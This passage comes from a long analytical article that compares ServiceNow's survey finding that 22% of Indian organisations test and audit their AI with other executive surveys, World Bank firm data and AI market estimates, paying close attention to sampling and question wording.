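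The Singapore results suggest that the governance score depends on much besides testing, so a country could do noticeably better on the item in India's headline with little change in its governance score. Singapore is eight points above the global figure on testing, auditing and managing AI risk. But its largest lead on any pillar is three points, in talent, so its governance score is at most three points above the global one.

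The benchmark of 78 can change between editions. In ServiceNow's first edition, published in 2024, the best organisation in the survey scored 71. Two years later the average Pacesetter scored 74, and the cut-off had risen from 50 to 60. Indian companies could improve their governance a great deal and still be 23 points behind if the Pacesetters improved by the same amount.

### Governance against spending

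"Lags" could also mean that governance hasn't kept up with investment. The Press Trust of India story in The Pioneer described "a widening gap" between investment in AI and the testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes needed to scale it safely. ServiceNow's India release gives the share of enterprises with such processes for only one year, so it doesn't show whether the gap is widening.

The 2026 results don't show whether the share of Indian organisations with these processes has grown since 2025. If the share was 10% in 2025, it grew by 120% to reach 22%, slightly more than ServiceNow's figure for growth in investment. If it was 22%, it didn't grow, and if it was 30%, it fell.

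The 119% and 22% figures are hard to compare because the first is a rate of growth in spending and the second is the share of Indian organisations with testing processes. Spending can keep doubling for years, but if that share also grew by 119% a year, it would reach 48% after one year and exceed 100% after two, which is impossible. Even in a country where nine in ten companies test their AI, the share could rise by only about 11%, and a headline writer could still contrast that with a doubling of investment.

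A survey could compare the growth of AI use with the growth of testing by asking each company how many AI systems it had this year and last, and how many of them it had tested. If the bank went from ten systems to twenty and from five tested systems to six, its testing would have fallen behind, even though it truthfully answered in both years that it had a testing process.

The country results don't suggest that fast growth in spending goes with weak testing either. Reported spending grew almost equally in India and Germany (119% and 118%), but Germany has the lowest share of organisations with testing processes in the table. British spending grew most slowly, by 102%, and Britain's share is only average. Five countries are too few to rule out a connection, and the growth figures have the problems already described.

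### Agents without testing

The survey better supports the claim that testing lags behind the AI companies already use. In India, 54% of organisations are deploying AI agents and 22% have the testing processes. If both percentages refer to all 350 organisations surveyed, at least 32%, or 112 organisations, are deploying agents without those processes. That is about three in five of those deploying agents. This minimum assumes that every organisation with the processes also deploys agents.

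| | Using AI agents | Using agents without the testing processes | With autonomous workflows | Have replaced old systems | Report data problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 54% | at least 32% | 11% | 18% | 74% |
| Worldwide | 59% | at least 39% | 9% | 16% | 71% |
| Singapore | 51% | at least 23% | 10% | 23% | not stated |
| Australia | not stated | | 8% | not stated | 72% |
| Germany | 58% | at least 42% | 11% | 15% | 72% |
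| United Kingdom | 63% | at least 43% | 6% | 17% | 73% |

The British figure for agents comes from Compare the Cloud. India does a little better than the world as a whole on this measure too. Globally, at least two in three organisations with agents lack the processes.

How worrying this is depends on what the agents do. If an agent drafts an email and an employee reads it before sending, the employee catches many of the mistakes. An agent that can issue refunds without approval needs much more testing. ServiceNow reported that 46% of German organisations so far use agents only as personal assistants within individual departments, which would be most of the 58% that use agents at all. The published results for India don't distinguish assistants from agents that act without approval.

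ServiceNow argues in the India release that every agent is "an identity with access to data, systems and decisions". That is a good reason to worry about agents, but it mainly supports having access rules, which set which records an agent may open, which payments it may make and who can switch it off. The 22% figure doesn't measure any of those. A company can strictly limit its agents without a formal audit, and even a yearly audit doesn't guarantee that agents' access is properly limited.

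Companies with autonomous workflows probably need testing most. They make up 11% of Indian organisations, while 22% of organisations have the testing processes, so all of the companies with autonomous workflows could be testing their AI, or only a few. ThoughtLab should be able to tell which from the answers it already has.

### Why so few companies have autonomous workflows

ServiceNow attributes the gap between the 54% and the 11% to Indian caution about letting AI act independently. About 20% of Indian companies with agents have gone on to autonomous workflows, compared with just under 20% in Singapore, 19% in Germany, 15% worldwide and under 10% in Britain. India's differences from Singapore and Germany are far too small to matter, but especially strong caution would probably make India's share relatively low, and none of these comparisons suggests that it is.

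Indian leaders don't seem unusually worried either. Data privacy and security worried 50% of them, compared with 54% in Australia and 58% in Singapore. Transparency and misinformation worried 60% of leaders in India and 62% in Australia.

The India release also separates answers that seem to belong together. The Australian release puts data quality, transparency and privacy in one list of the main challenges for executives. For India, ServiceNow lists transparency (60%), regulation (55%) and privacy (50%) as the considerations behind the gap. Further down, in a passage about the foundations that companies need to strengthen, it reports that 74% named data accuracy, access and management, and 56% named integration with old systems. If ThoughtLab drew all five answers from the same question, the most common answer in India was problems with data, and old systems came third. A company with inconsistent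 customer records may hold back from autonomous workflows simply because the workflows wouldn't work.

Old systems and poor data are plausible obstacles to autonomous workflows, but the country results offer little support for this explanation. An agent that takes a loan from application to payout has to read and write in every system along the way, and one of those may be a thirty-year-old ledger that other software can't reach. Yet Singapore, which has replaced the most of its old systems, has about as many autonomous workflows as Germany, which has replaced the least. The countries are so similar on old systems and data, though, that comparing them could easily miss a real effect.

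Missing governance is another possible explanation. ServiceNow introduces the agent figures with the 22% and the words "The gap is already visible", and the Press Trust went further, writing that "the lack of good governance is already impacting operational depth". Yet Germany has the fewest organisations with testing processes and ties with India for the highest figure for autonomous workflows. Missing governance is also hard to combine with caution as an explanation, because a company that restricts its agents when it can't yet test them properly is governing its AI sensibly.

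Companies may also need more time. In CX Today's interview *ServiceNow On Why U.K. AI Maturity Lags Soaring Spend*, Adam Spearing, ServiceNow's head of AI innovation for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, explained the British results by saying that much of the investment so far has been exploratory and that many companies are about to move from pilots to live use. The Singapore figures fit this explanation well. Use of agents there rose from 22% to 51% in a year, so more than half of the organisations with agents may have had them for less than twelve months. If Indian companies took up agents at a similar pace, recent adoption could explain most of the low share of autonomous workflows, without caution or old systems as further causes. Spearing's account is somewhat at odds with Struble's, in which 59% of organisations worldwide have already moved beyond piloting agents.

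Part of the gap could come from the definitions. Diana David, ServiceNow's director of futures, described autonomous workflows to a Fortune conference as multi-step workflows "not checked by human beings at every step", according to Lichtenberg. ServiceNow defines agentic tools in nearly the same way, as tools that act without human input at each step, so one manager might count an agent that handles a three-step refund as an autonomous workflow while another counts it as an agentic tool.

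Comparing Pacesetters with other organisations does not show which explanation is right. Pacesetters are more likely to have autonomous workflows (36% against 2%), but they are also ahead on almost everything else. For example, 64% integrate their data before using AI at scale, against 14% of others. Any of these differences could be the cause, and autonomous workflows may themselves raise a company's score enough to make it a Pacesetter.

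A more useful comparison would be among the 189 or so Indian organisations that use agents. ThoughtLab could check whether autonomous workflows are more common among those that have replaced their old systems, those that have testing processes, or those that didn't name privacy and misinformation as worries. The results would be rough because the autonomous group has about 38 Indian organisations, but the worldwide sample has about 400.

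## What other executive surveys of Indian companies found

About a dozen organisations, including ServiceNow, published survey results on AI in Indian companies between February 2025 and September 2026. The others are mostly consultancies and technology companies. Their governance results range from 8% to 60%, depending on what they asked, and none found that Indian companies' AI spending had doubled over the past year.

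### From written policies to working audits

In a poll released in May 2026 by ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and privacy, 49% of Indian organisations reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, one of the higher figures. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) gives only the worldwide share, which rose from 28% in 2025 to 38%. The Indian figure comes from IANS's *86 pc Indian employees use AI, but ROI and governance lag*, which reports a rise from 32% in 2025 and gives the number of Indian respondents as 265. Another 23% reported a limited policy, so about 72% had some kind of policy. The respondents were specialists, not senior managers, and ISACA sells credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk to such specialists.

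*Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), a report by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, found that 60% of organisations had basic AI governance policies, 34% carried out regular audits, and 19% had done structured risk assessments that covered legal, ethical and social harms. The firm's cyber-risk practice surveyed heads of IT, technology, security and risk. Three-quarters of them worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees, and two-thirds worked in finance or technology.

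The most alarming result was that 81% had "partial or no control" over AI monitoring and governance metrics. In its press release, *A&M report highlights need for stronger governance and security* (2025), Alvarez & Marsal instead reported that 81% "lack full visibility" of how their AI is monitored or governed. Control and visibility are different, and both versions group companies that have most of their monitoring in place with those that have none.

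Alvarez & Marsal doesn't state how many people took part, but one figure suggests a likely number. The firm reports that 40.74% of organisations are implementing or reviewing governance frameworks. That equals 11 out of 27, and with fewer than 600 respondents, only 27 or a multiple of it can produce the same percentage. The other results also fit 27, since 15% would be four people, 19% five and 81% twenty-two. If only 27 people answered, the 19% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, even if the firm picked them at random.

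KPMG's *Generative AI survey report 2025* (2025), from the accounting firm's Indian arm, reports that 53% of company boards have issued responsible-use policies, 24% have regular audits of AI and 8% have an AI ethics board. It surveyed 62 board members, whose nationality it doesn't state. The report credits the survey to KPMG's board centre in the United States, but KPMG's American study, *2025 Survey* (2025), had 93 respondents and different results. The Indian report describes its findings as being about Indian organisations, so the most likely explanation is that KPMG asked directors in India the American survey's questions.

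The 53% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the directors said their company was "developing" a responsible-use policy, which would include a company still on its first draft. In the American survey, 70% chose that answer, but only 43% said in reply to another question that their company had published guidelines and told staff about them.

Another reason for care with KPMG's Indian report is that two tables in its appendix repeat figures from other questions. One covers a question on AI agents for which directors could choose only one answer, yet the percentages add up to 240. The report's statement that 61% of respondents are not actively exploring agents and other new forms of AI seems to come from this mistake. Only 8% of the American directors gave that answer. The governance figures, however, are the same in the chart and the appendix.

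The Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a business association, and the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed managers who run their companies' AI projects. The Tribune's *AI increases decision making capability* (2025) called governance "a red flag" because only 23% had implemented AI ethics and governance frameworks. But in CII and Protiviti's *AI Trends and Future Impact* (2025), the 23% is one of four answers that add up to 96%, so the managers probably had to pick one. Another 41% picked regular bias audits, external audits or third-party reviews, 18% picked tools for explaining AI decisions or using AI responsibly, and 14% had no formal process. If so, a company with both a framework and regular audits could have been counted in the 41%, and the share with a framework could be anywhere from 23% to 82%. The Tribune also described the 41% as companies "open to" audits, but CII and Protiviti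 wrote that companies were carrying them out.

The computer and server maker Lenovo commissioned the research firm IDC to survey IT and business decision-makers for its *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025). According to Digital Terminal's *Lenovo Launches 2025 CIO Playbook Focused on Growing AI Spending in APAC*, 19% of Indian heads of IT had fully implemented policies on AI governance, risk and compliance, compared with 24% worldwide.

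The table below orders these results by how much each practice requires of a company, from a written policy to audits.

| What the company has | Share | Survey | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI governance policies | 60% | Alvarez & Marsal | December 2025 |
| A responsible-use policy, possibly still in draft | 53% | KPMG | December 2025 |
| A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 49% | ISACA | May 2026 |
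| A recognised risk and governance framework | 24% | KPMG | December 2025 |
| An ethics and governance framework, as the only answer chosen | 23% | CII and Protiviti | February 2025 |
| Fully implemented governance, risk and compliance policies | 19% | Lenovo | 2025 |
| Structured risk assessments | 19% | Alvarez & Marsal | December 2025 |
| Testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes | 22% | ServiceNow | September 2026 |
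| Regular audits of AI use | 24% | KPMG | December 2025 |
| Regular audits with a focus on compliance | 34% | Alvarez & Marsal | December 2025 |
| Regular bias audits, external audits or third-party reviews, as the only answer chosen | 41% | CII and Protiviti | February 2025 |

The shares drop sharply once, between having a policy and putting one into practice. They then stop falling, and are higher for audits than for risk assessments. This may be partly because large companies already have auditors, and adding AI to a yearly audit plan is easier than setting up a new kind of assessment. The table leaves out KPMG's 8% figure for ethics boards because a company can govern its AI strictly without one.

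### Wording, sample or date

Differences in question wording seem to explain most of the spread. The clearest evidence comes from surveys that asked the same people several questions at once, because differences in sample or date cannot affect the comparison. In Alvarez & Marsal's survey, 60% of respondents reported basic policies, but 19% reported structured risk assessments. In KPMG's, 53% reported a responsible-use policy and 24% reported audits.

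The sample matters too, though apparently less. KPMG's two surveys used the same governance question. In the Indian report, 53% of respondents reported having policies, compared with 70% in the American one. The figures were 24% and 40% for recognised frameworks, and 24% and 25% for regular audits. The two larger gaps are only just outside the margin of error of about 15 points, because the surveys had just 62 and 93 respondents.

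The surveys' dates can't account for the pattern in the table. The results from December 2025 alone range from 19% to 60%, and ServiceNow's 22%, the newest figure, is among the lowest. But policies are clearly spreading, so a survey from early 2025 is probably out of date on this question. IANS reported from ISACA's poll that the share with formal policies in India had risen by 17 points in a year. Some of that may reflect different respondents, but the worldwide share also rose by 10 points.

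Several results lie between 19% and 24%, but they don't confirm the 22%, because some of that closeness is luck. CII and Protiviti's 23% would probably have been higher if managers could have chosen more than one answer, and Alvarez & Marsal's 19% may represent five people. There is better support for the finding that policies are more common than the checks that would put them into effect, which held in the two surveys that asked the same people about policies and checks.

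### How far companies have got with AI

Results on the use of AI vary just as widely. Alvarez & Marsal found that 15% of organisations had deployed AI extensively across business units and customer contacts. In August 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) reported that 30% of Indian executives had fully integrated AI at scale across the enterprise. In November, EY and CII surveyed 200 organisations about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. EY's *Is India ready for Agentic AI?* reports that 10% were scaling their uses of it across the business, while 47% had several uses live.

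EY described the November results as a shift "from pilots to performance". It had some grounds for this, since 36% of companies in its previous survey had not tried a proof of concept, a small trial to see whether an idea works. But in the new survey 44% were still running proofs of concept or early pilots, almost as many as the 47% with several AI uses live.

Deloitte (2026) reported the highest figure for extensive use, with 40% of Indian respondents describing their use of AI as significant or full, against about 28% worldwide. The Indian sample had over 200 leaders, according to Rediff's *Indian Companies Outpace Global Peers in AI Implementation, Reveals Deloitte Report* (2026), so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might be due to how companies were selected. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* describes the respondents as coming from organisations "on the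 leading edge of AI". The survey therefore compares advanced users in India with advanced users elsewhere, and the companies that count as advanced may differ between countries.

The surveys also disagree about data readiness. In the *AI Momentum Survey* (2026) by the business data company Dun & Bradstreet, only 4% of Indian businesses called their data fully ready to support AI at scale. Two months earlier, the business software company SAP reported in *Overall, AI ROI projected to rise from 22% to 39%* (2026) that 63% were "data ready for AI". Much of the difference could come from the threshold each company set for "ready". In Dun & Bradstreet's survey, another 30% considered their data mostly ready and 58% partially ready, so its headline figure could have been 4%, 34% or 92%, depending on which answers it counted.

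India's 4% compares with 6% worldwide in Dun & Bradstreet's *AI Momentum Survey of 10,000 Businesses* (2026), but the gap doesn't show that India is behind. The company doesn't give the size of its Indian sample. If it divided the 10,000 businesses equally among the survey's 32 countries, about 310 would be Indian, and a two-point gap could easily be chance.

### Does anyone else find a doubling?

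Lenovo comes closest, but its figures are forecasts. CIO&Leader's *Lenovo Study* reported from the 2025 edition of the IDC survey that AI spending in India was "set to increase 2.7 times", an increase of 170%. A year later, Analytics Insight's *Lenovo CIO Playbook 2026* (2026) gave expected growth of 19%. Companies might well have expected to slow down after such a large increase, but IDC could also have changed the question between editions. A changed question could also explain why ServiceNow's figure jumped from under 9% to 110%.

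| Survey | Change in Indian companies' AI spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, 2026 | up 119% | past year |
| Lenovo, 2025 | up 170% | forecast |
| Lenovo, 2026 | up 19% | forecast for one year |
| SAP, 2025 | up 33% | forecast for two years |
| SAP, 2026 | up 45% | forecast for two years |

SAP's forecasts come to about 15% and 20% a year, close to Lenovo's more recent figure. But forecasts can't disprove a doubling that has already happened.

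SAP's estimates of company spending on AI are more useful here. In November 2025, SAP's *93% Indian Businesses Expect Positive Returns on AI Investments Within Three Years* (2025) put the average at $31 million. The June 2026 edition put it at $25.9 million, about 16% lower. Oxford Economics worked on both editions, each of which had 200 Indian respondents.

The fall may not be real, because in a sample of 200, a single company that spends $1 billion raises the average by $5 million, almost the whole difference between the two editions. But if Indian companies' total spending had grown by 119%, the second average would probably have been around $68 million, and only a very large change in the sample could have reduced that to $25.9 million. The two editions are less than a year apart, so they may not cover a full year's growth. SAP's *Business Value of AI Is Spiking, Driven by Increased Adoption*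 (2026) reports that average spending worldwide, where the samples are much larger, "increased slightly" to $28 million, from $26.7 million the year before. This is the strongest evidence against reading ServiceNow's growth figures as growth in total spending.

The other surveys asked only whether spending would rise. In Deloitte's survey, 94% of Indian organisations expected an increase over the next year. In Dun & Bradstreet's, 56% expected a moderate increase, 13% a significant one and 31% no change. These answers are consistent with almost any rate of growth, so they neither support nor contradict ServiceNow's findings on spending growth.

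EY's findings on budgets are harder to reconcile with ServiceNow's. EY's *India's AI shift from pilots to performance* (2025) reports that more than 95% of the 200 organisations spent less than a fifth of their IT budget on AI, and only 4% spent more. ServiceNow's average was 16.6%. If the top 4% put 40% of their budgets into AI, the rest would have to average 15.6% to reach that figure, with nearly all of them below 20%. This is possible, but it would mean that few of the companies had only begun to use AI. The Bain estimate by Nayak and colleagues, that AI projects take roughly 6–10% of technology spending, is more consistent with EY's result. BCG's survey remains the best support for a doubling, but its result was worldwide and based on expected spending.

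### What agreement among such surveys is worth

When several surveys reach similar results, readers naturally trust each of them more. How much more depends on whether the surveys share the same faults. One can break down any survey's result like this:

result = true share + error shared with the other surveys + the survey's own error

Averaging many surveys tends to cancel out their separate errors, such as the luck of who replied, but not an error they all share. Suppose that 10% of all Indian companies using AI audit it, but 25% of those with more than 1,000 employees do. Six surveys of these larger companies would all give results near 25%, so their average would be about 15 points too high for Indian companies using AI as a whole.

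These samples favour large companies and keen users of AI. Every Indian business in Dun & Bradstreet's survey had AI projects under way, which would be surprising in a representative sample of Indian firms. The World Bank's survey, covered in the next section, gives a much better idea of what ordinary companies do.

The surveys are not fully independent of each other. CII was a partner in the Protiviti and EY surveys, and Rajiv Memani signed a foreword to EY's report as both president of CII and chairman and chief executive of EY India. Oxford Economics worked for both SAP and ServiceNow.

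Sponsors' interests also influence what the surveys look for. Alvarez & Marsal's cyber-risk practice found weak AI security, Dun & Bradstreet found that companies' data wasn't ready, and ISACA found gaps in policy and training. Each sells something that could help with the problem it found. All of them may be right, since a company can have poor security, poor data and untrained staff. But their agreement is weak evidence that Indian companies need outside help, because few consultancies would pay to publicise the opposite. TechFinitive's *What you need to know from the Lenovo/IDC CIO Playbook 2026* likewise notes that Lenovo wants companies to buy AI infrastructure, particularly its own.

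It is harder to tell which way self-reporting biases the results. Senior managers may overrate their own companies, which would make governance look better than it is, but a head of security may hope that a bleak survey will help win a bigger budget. Some respondents don't know the answer. In ISACA's worldwide poll of people who work in audit, security and related fields, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system when something goes wrong. If a questionnaire has no "don't know" option, respondents like these have to guess.

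Journalists can also add errors. IANS reported in its headline that 86% of Indian employees use AI. In ISACA's release, the corresponding worldwide figure, 90%, is the share of respondents who believe that employees in their organisation use AI. If the Indian question was the same, the 86% would include a respondent who knew of only three chatbot users in a company of a thousand people.

Despite these faults, the surveys reach people who are otherwise hard to question, such as company directors and heads of security. These people are better placed than most to know whether a policy exists or an audit took place, and questions about such facts leave less room for wishful thinking than questions about whether a company is "ready". Two-thirds of Alvarez & Marsal's respondents admitted to having no formal audits or only occasional ones, which carries some weight even though the group was small.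 Repeated questions are also useful, and ISACA's survey is the only one here that tracks formal AI policies in India from one year to the next.

The surveys also cover things that official statistics don't. In Alvarez & Marsal's, 22% of companies assessed their AI suppliers and 15% had a plan for when an AI system fails. The central bank has asked financial firms about their AI controls, but for companies such as car makers and hospital chains there is usually no public record of whether anyone audits their AI, so a survey of managers is often the only evidence.

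## What a World Bank survey of firms and investment data show

The executive surveys mostly reached large companies that were already keen on AI. On 6 October 2026 the World Bank published results for a much broader group of Indian businesses, and about three-quarters of them did not use AI at all. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) gives the share that do as about 23%, against 43% in the United States. The Bank's India Development Update has the same findings, and Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reported them in more detail:

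| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 23.4% | 42.7% |
| Firms that pay for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Score on the World Bank's AI Adoption Index | 0.27 | 0.85 |

### Whom the World Bank asked

The World Bank (2026) collected the Indian answers by telephone in March and April 2026. The research company NielsenIQ called some of the businesses already interviewed for the Bank's standard survey of Indian business conditions, which had 10,479 interviews. It completed 1,355 interviews in seven languages. The questions covered the use of technology and AI, its place in business operations, jobs, constraints on using it, expectations and policies.

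The results represent registered establishments with five or more employees in manufacturing, construction, wholesale and retail trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, information and communication, professional services, and a few other sectors, such as travel agencies and repair shops. The survey excludes finance, so the bank with the loan assistant could not have taken part. The headline of Business Today's *Around 75% of firms in India are still not using artificial intelligence* (2026) is therefore slightly too broad. If the survey had included tiny and informal businesses, the share without AI would almost certainly have been higher.

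An establishment is a single place of business, though the press coverage refers to firms. A clothing chain with 300 shops and one AI system at head office could count as 300 establishments, and a shop manager who didn't know about the system would answer no when asked about AI use.

Large businesses are rare, so a survey that picked establishments purely at random would reach hardly any of them. The World Bank instead sampled separately within groups of businesses and then weighted the answers:

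share using AI = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if business i uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is the number of establishments that business i represents. Because many businesses from the original survey did not take part in the second one, the World Bank multiplied each original weight by an adjustment factor. Such a factor can correct for having too few small shops among the 1,355, for example, but not fully for differences in owners' interest in the subject. If owners who used AI were more willing to take a call about it, 23.4% is too high.

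With simple random sampling, the 23.4% would have a margin of error of 2.3 points either way. Weighting usually widens the margin, but hardly enough for chance in the Indian sample to explain the 19-point gap with the United States. The World Bank has also made the questionnaire, a technical report and the data available, so other researchers can work out results by business size or sector, which they can't do with ServiceNow's published percentages.

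The American figure is uncertain. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes another representative survey, by researchers at three central banks and an Australian university, in which roughly 70% of US firms had adopted AI. The two surveys may have covered different sizes of firm or defined AI differently. Comparing India's 23.4% with that 70% would give a gap of about 47 points instead of 19. Comparing the World Bank's figures for the two countries is probably better, but that also depends on how similar the two countries' samples and questions were.

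### Free use and paid use

If every firm that pays for AI also uses it, about 15% of the Indian firms that use AI pay for it (3.5 ÷ 23.4). In the United States, the share is 54%. A wholesaler whose clerk drafts letters with a free chatbot uses AI but adds nothing to AI spending. The same might be true of a design studio whose picture editor now includes AI features at no extra charge.

This kind of use still needs some governance. The clerk might paste a customer's bank details into the chatbot, and the wholesaler would probably have no record of it. A short rule about what staff may not paste would help more here than a yearly audit.

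AI adoption in India was close to zero in mid-2024 and has risen sharply since late that year, according to Free Press Journal's *World Bank Raises India GDP Growth Forecast To 7.1% For FY27*. Taken literally, "close to zero" is hard to believe, since Indian companies were buying AI for fraud checks and sales forecasts well before then. The World Bank set up these surveys to study generative AI, and many respondents may have thought only of chatbots and similar tools. Either way, most of the businesses that use AI must have started recently. That would help explain why so few pay for it, and a new user that does start paying can easily double its spending in a year.

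According to Basu, the components of the AI Adoption Index include purchases of AI software, the use of advanced AI applications and the use of AI in core business functions. India's score is about 32% of the American score. This falls between the corresponding ratios for any use of AI (55%) and for paying for AI (15%), as one would expect if deeper use raises the score.

America's published score of 0.85 is too high for the index to be an average of firms' scores from 0 to 1 with non-users at zero. If 42.7% of American firms use AI, that average could not exceed 0.427. Perhaps firms can score more than 1, for instance because the index counts several uses. If so, and if non-users score zero, the average Indian user scores about 1.2 (0.27 ÷ 0.234) and the average American user about 2.0 (0.85 ÷ 0.427). American firms would then be ahead both in the share that use AI and in how much the average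 user does with it.

None of the three components Basu lists concerns testing or oversight. The survey's policy questions are probably about government policy, since the published answers are about what would encourage firms to adopt AI. Better digital infrastructure was named by 72% and better tertiary education by 55%.

### How nearly every company and one in four can both be right

Every Indian business surveyed by Dun & Bradstreet had AI projects under way. Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026) puts at-scale AI use at 62% in product development and 48% in supply chains. These results are compatible with the World Bank's because they describe different businesses.

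Suppose a country has 10,000 registered establishments, of which 200 are large, and 90% of the large ones and 22% of the others use AI. There are then 180 + 2,156 = 2,336 users, or 23.4% of the total. Even if every respondent answered truthfully, a survey of all establishments would find 23.4%, a survey of only the large ones would find 90%, and one that also required respondents to have AI projects would find 100%.

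Investors' choices have a similar effect, because funds look for companies that expect to grow fast, and such companies are probably quicker than most to try new technology. The World Bank's *How AI travels* describes a June 2025 survey by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private business. The survey covered more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries, all backed by investment funds, and roughly 40% of those in emerging markets used AI. That is well above the Indian share nine months later, although the countries differ too.

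The surveys also differ on what managers expect. According to Daily Excelsior's *Nearly half of Indian firms live on AI, but budgets remain tight*, 76% of business leaders in the EY and CII survey believed generative AI would have a significant business impact. In the World Bank's survey, nearly three-quarters of firms expected little or no productivity gain from faster AI development over the next three years, while about 8% expected gains of 20% or more. Part of the contrast arises because the surveys asked different questions, and AI could affect a business without making it more productive. But some firms, such as a construction firm with eight workers, may also be right to expect little from AI. The World Bank estimates that only 14% of Indian workers have jobs where AI can complement their work and raise their productivity, Business Today reported.

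### Counting firms and counting money

A small share of paying firms also says little about how fast spending grows. Take 1,000 firms, of which 35 pay for AI, the same 3.5% as in the World Bank's survey:

| | Firms | AI spending per firm last year | AI spending per firm this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 5 | 200 million rupees | 400 million rupees |
| Small firms that pay | 30 | 1 million rupees | 1 million rupees |
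| Firms that pay nothing | 965 | 0 | 0 |
| All firms together | 1,000 | 1,030 million rupees in total | 2,030 million rupees in total |

Total spending has risen by 97%, but the share of firms that pay is still 3.5%. A survey of the five large firms would find that AI investment had doubled, even though almost no firms in a representative survey would be paying for AI. The typical paying firm has not increased its spending, and the average rise among the 35 paying firms is only 14%.

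Here the average rise is far lower than the rise in the total because the largest spenders grew fastest, whereas it was far higher in the earlier example of three firms because the smallest spender did. India could be closer to either example, depending on which firms are raising their spending, and the World Bank's published results don't cover how much firms spend.

The 965 firms that pay nothing for AI also have no growth rate, because a percentage rise can't be calculated from zero. If the 119% is an average of companies' individual rises, it covers only companies that already spent on AI the year before. The World Bank's figures suggest this group is a very small part of Indian business, though it probably includes many of the largest companies.

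### Four kinds of AI investment

Basu's article sets the low adoption figures against a surge in "AI investment", but the investment in question is investors' money, which ServiceNow didn't measure. At least four different sums go by that name:

| | Who pays | An example from the bank's loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own spending on AI | The bank | Software licence and staff |
| Private AI investment | Investors | A venture fund's stake in the start-up behind the assistant |
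| Data-centre spending | The data centre's owner | The building and servers that run the assistant |
| Public money | The government | A grant that helps the start-up develop its model |

Adding these together would count some money more than once. If the fund puts 500 million rupees into the start-up, and the start-up pays 300 million of it to the data centre's owner, who spends it on servers, that 300 million appears under both private investment and data centres. The bank's licence fee may also later help pay for the same servers.

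Private AI investment in India rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025, according to the India Development Update. Sangeetha G (2026), in *India To Grow by 7.1% in FY27*, called this a threefold increase. The increase was 242%, about twice ServiceNow's growth rate, but a few deals can make this total jump. A single $1 billion funding round would account for about a third of the increase.

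Basu infers that the surge in investment "has yet to translate into comparable adoption" across formal businesses. Investment and adoption needn't rise together, at least not within a year. An Indian start-up may take several years to turn its investors' money into a product, and may then sell it mainly to American customers. A wholesaler in Jaipur can adopt a foreign chatbot without any investment in an Indian AI company.

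Data-centre spending is just as loosely connected to what Indian companies do with AI. Owners announce large sums they will spend over several years, and much of the capacity may serve ordinary websites or customers abroad. A bank that rents computing for AI pays only a monthly bill, which can double in a year even if no one builds a new data centre.

The IndiaAI Mission is the central government's main programme for funding AI, and it supports computing capacity, data, skills and start-ups. Governments tend to announce such programmes as one sum that ministries may take years to spend, so one can't compare it directly with a single year of private investment. Public money can also reduce companies' own spending, for example if a start-up gets subsidised computing that it would otherwise have bought at full price.

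Companies' own AI spending is the hardest of the four to total for a whole country. Accounting rules don't require companies to report it separately, and it is unclear which companies to include. For example, multinationals run large offices in India, known as global capability centres. When one of these offices buys AI, the work happens in India but a foreign parent may pay. Their staff grew from 1.9 million in 2024 to 2.36 million in 2025, though Basu rightly warns against treating these as AI jobs.

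### Market estimates and the 119%

The closest figure to a national total for enterprise AI investment is an estimate of the AI market, which usually adds up suppliers' sales of software, hardware and services. This estimate includes government purchases but not the salaries of companies' own AI staff.

The Indian government's Press Information Bureau reports that the country's AI market grew from $2.97 billion to $7.63 billion and will reach $131.31 billion by 2032, growing 42.2% a year. Growing from $7.63 billion to $131.31 billion at that rate would take about eight years, so the $7.63 billion must be for about 2024. The $2.97 billion is probably for 2020, because Bain's *From Buzz to Reality* quotes an estimate of $3 billion for that year from the research firm IDC. IDC expected the market to grow 20% a year over the following five years.

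| | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, quoted by Bain | 20% | forecast for five years from 2020 |
| Press Information Bureau | about 27% | probably 2020 to 2024 |
| Press Information Bureau | 42.2% | forecast to 2032 |
| ServiceNow | 119% | past year, reported in 2026 |

All three market rates are far below ServiceNow's 119%. At 42.2% a year, a market takes about two years to double, compared with less than one at 119%. If the Indian market grew by 119% every year from 2024, it would pass the size forecast for 2032 during 2028. The comparison can't rule out one exceptional year, though, because the data on past growth probably end in 2024, before companies took up AI agents in large numbers, and the later rate is only a forecast.

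The market estimates are also hard to reconcile with what executives say they spend. SAP's survey of June 2026 put average AI spending at $25.9 million per Indian company. About 295 companies spending that much would account for the whole market of $7.63 billion. Even if the market grew by 42.2% a year to about $15.4 billion in 2026, about 600 companies would account for all of it. A few very large spenders may have raised SAP's average, and its respondents probably counted staff and other costs that don't go to AI suppliers. The mismatch is another reason not to estimate national AI spending by multiplying a survey average by a number of companies.

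Neither the market estimates nor the investment figures measure governance. If a bank buys software to supervise its AI, the price could count towards the market estimate even if nobody there uses the software.

The World Bank's survey allows a rough guess at how common AI testing is among ordinary businesses. If 22% of the AI users it covers had processes for testing, auditing and risk assessment, as in ServiceNow's sample, that would be about 5% of all establishments (0.234 × 0.22). The true share is probably lower, because small businesses using free chatbots have less reason to set up such processes and fewer people to run them. Most of the remaining establishments would have no AI to test.

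## What Indian law and regulators require, and what the central bank found

An Indian company that uses AI without testing or auditing it usually breaks no law. As of December 2026, India had no general AI statute, and the data protection duties closest to an AI audit had not yet taken effect. Lenders face more rules than most companies, but nearly all of those written with AI in mind are advisory. The law therefore probably did not require most organisations outside ServiceNow's 22% to have the processes the survey asked about.

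### Data protection duties that start in 2027

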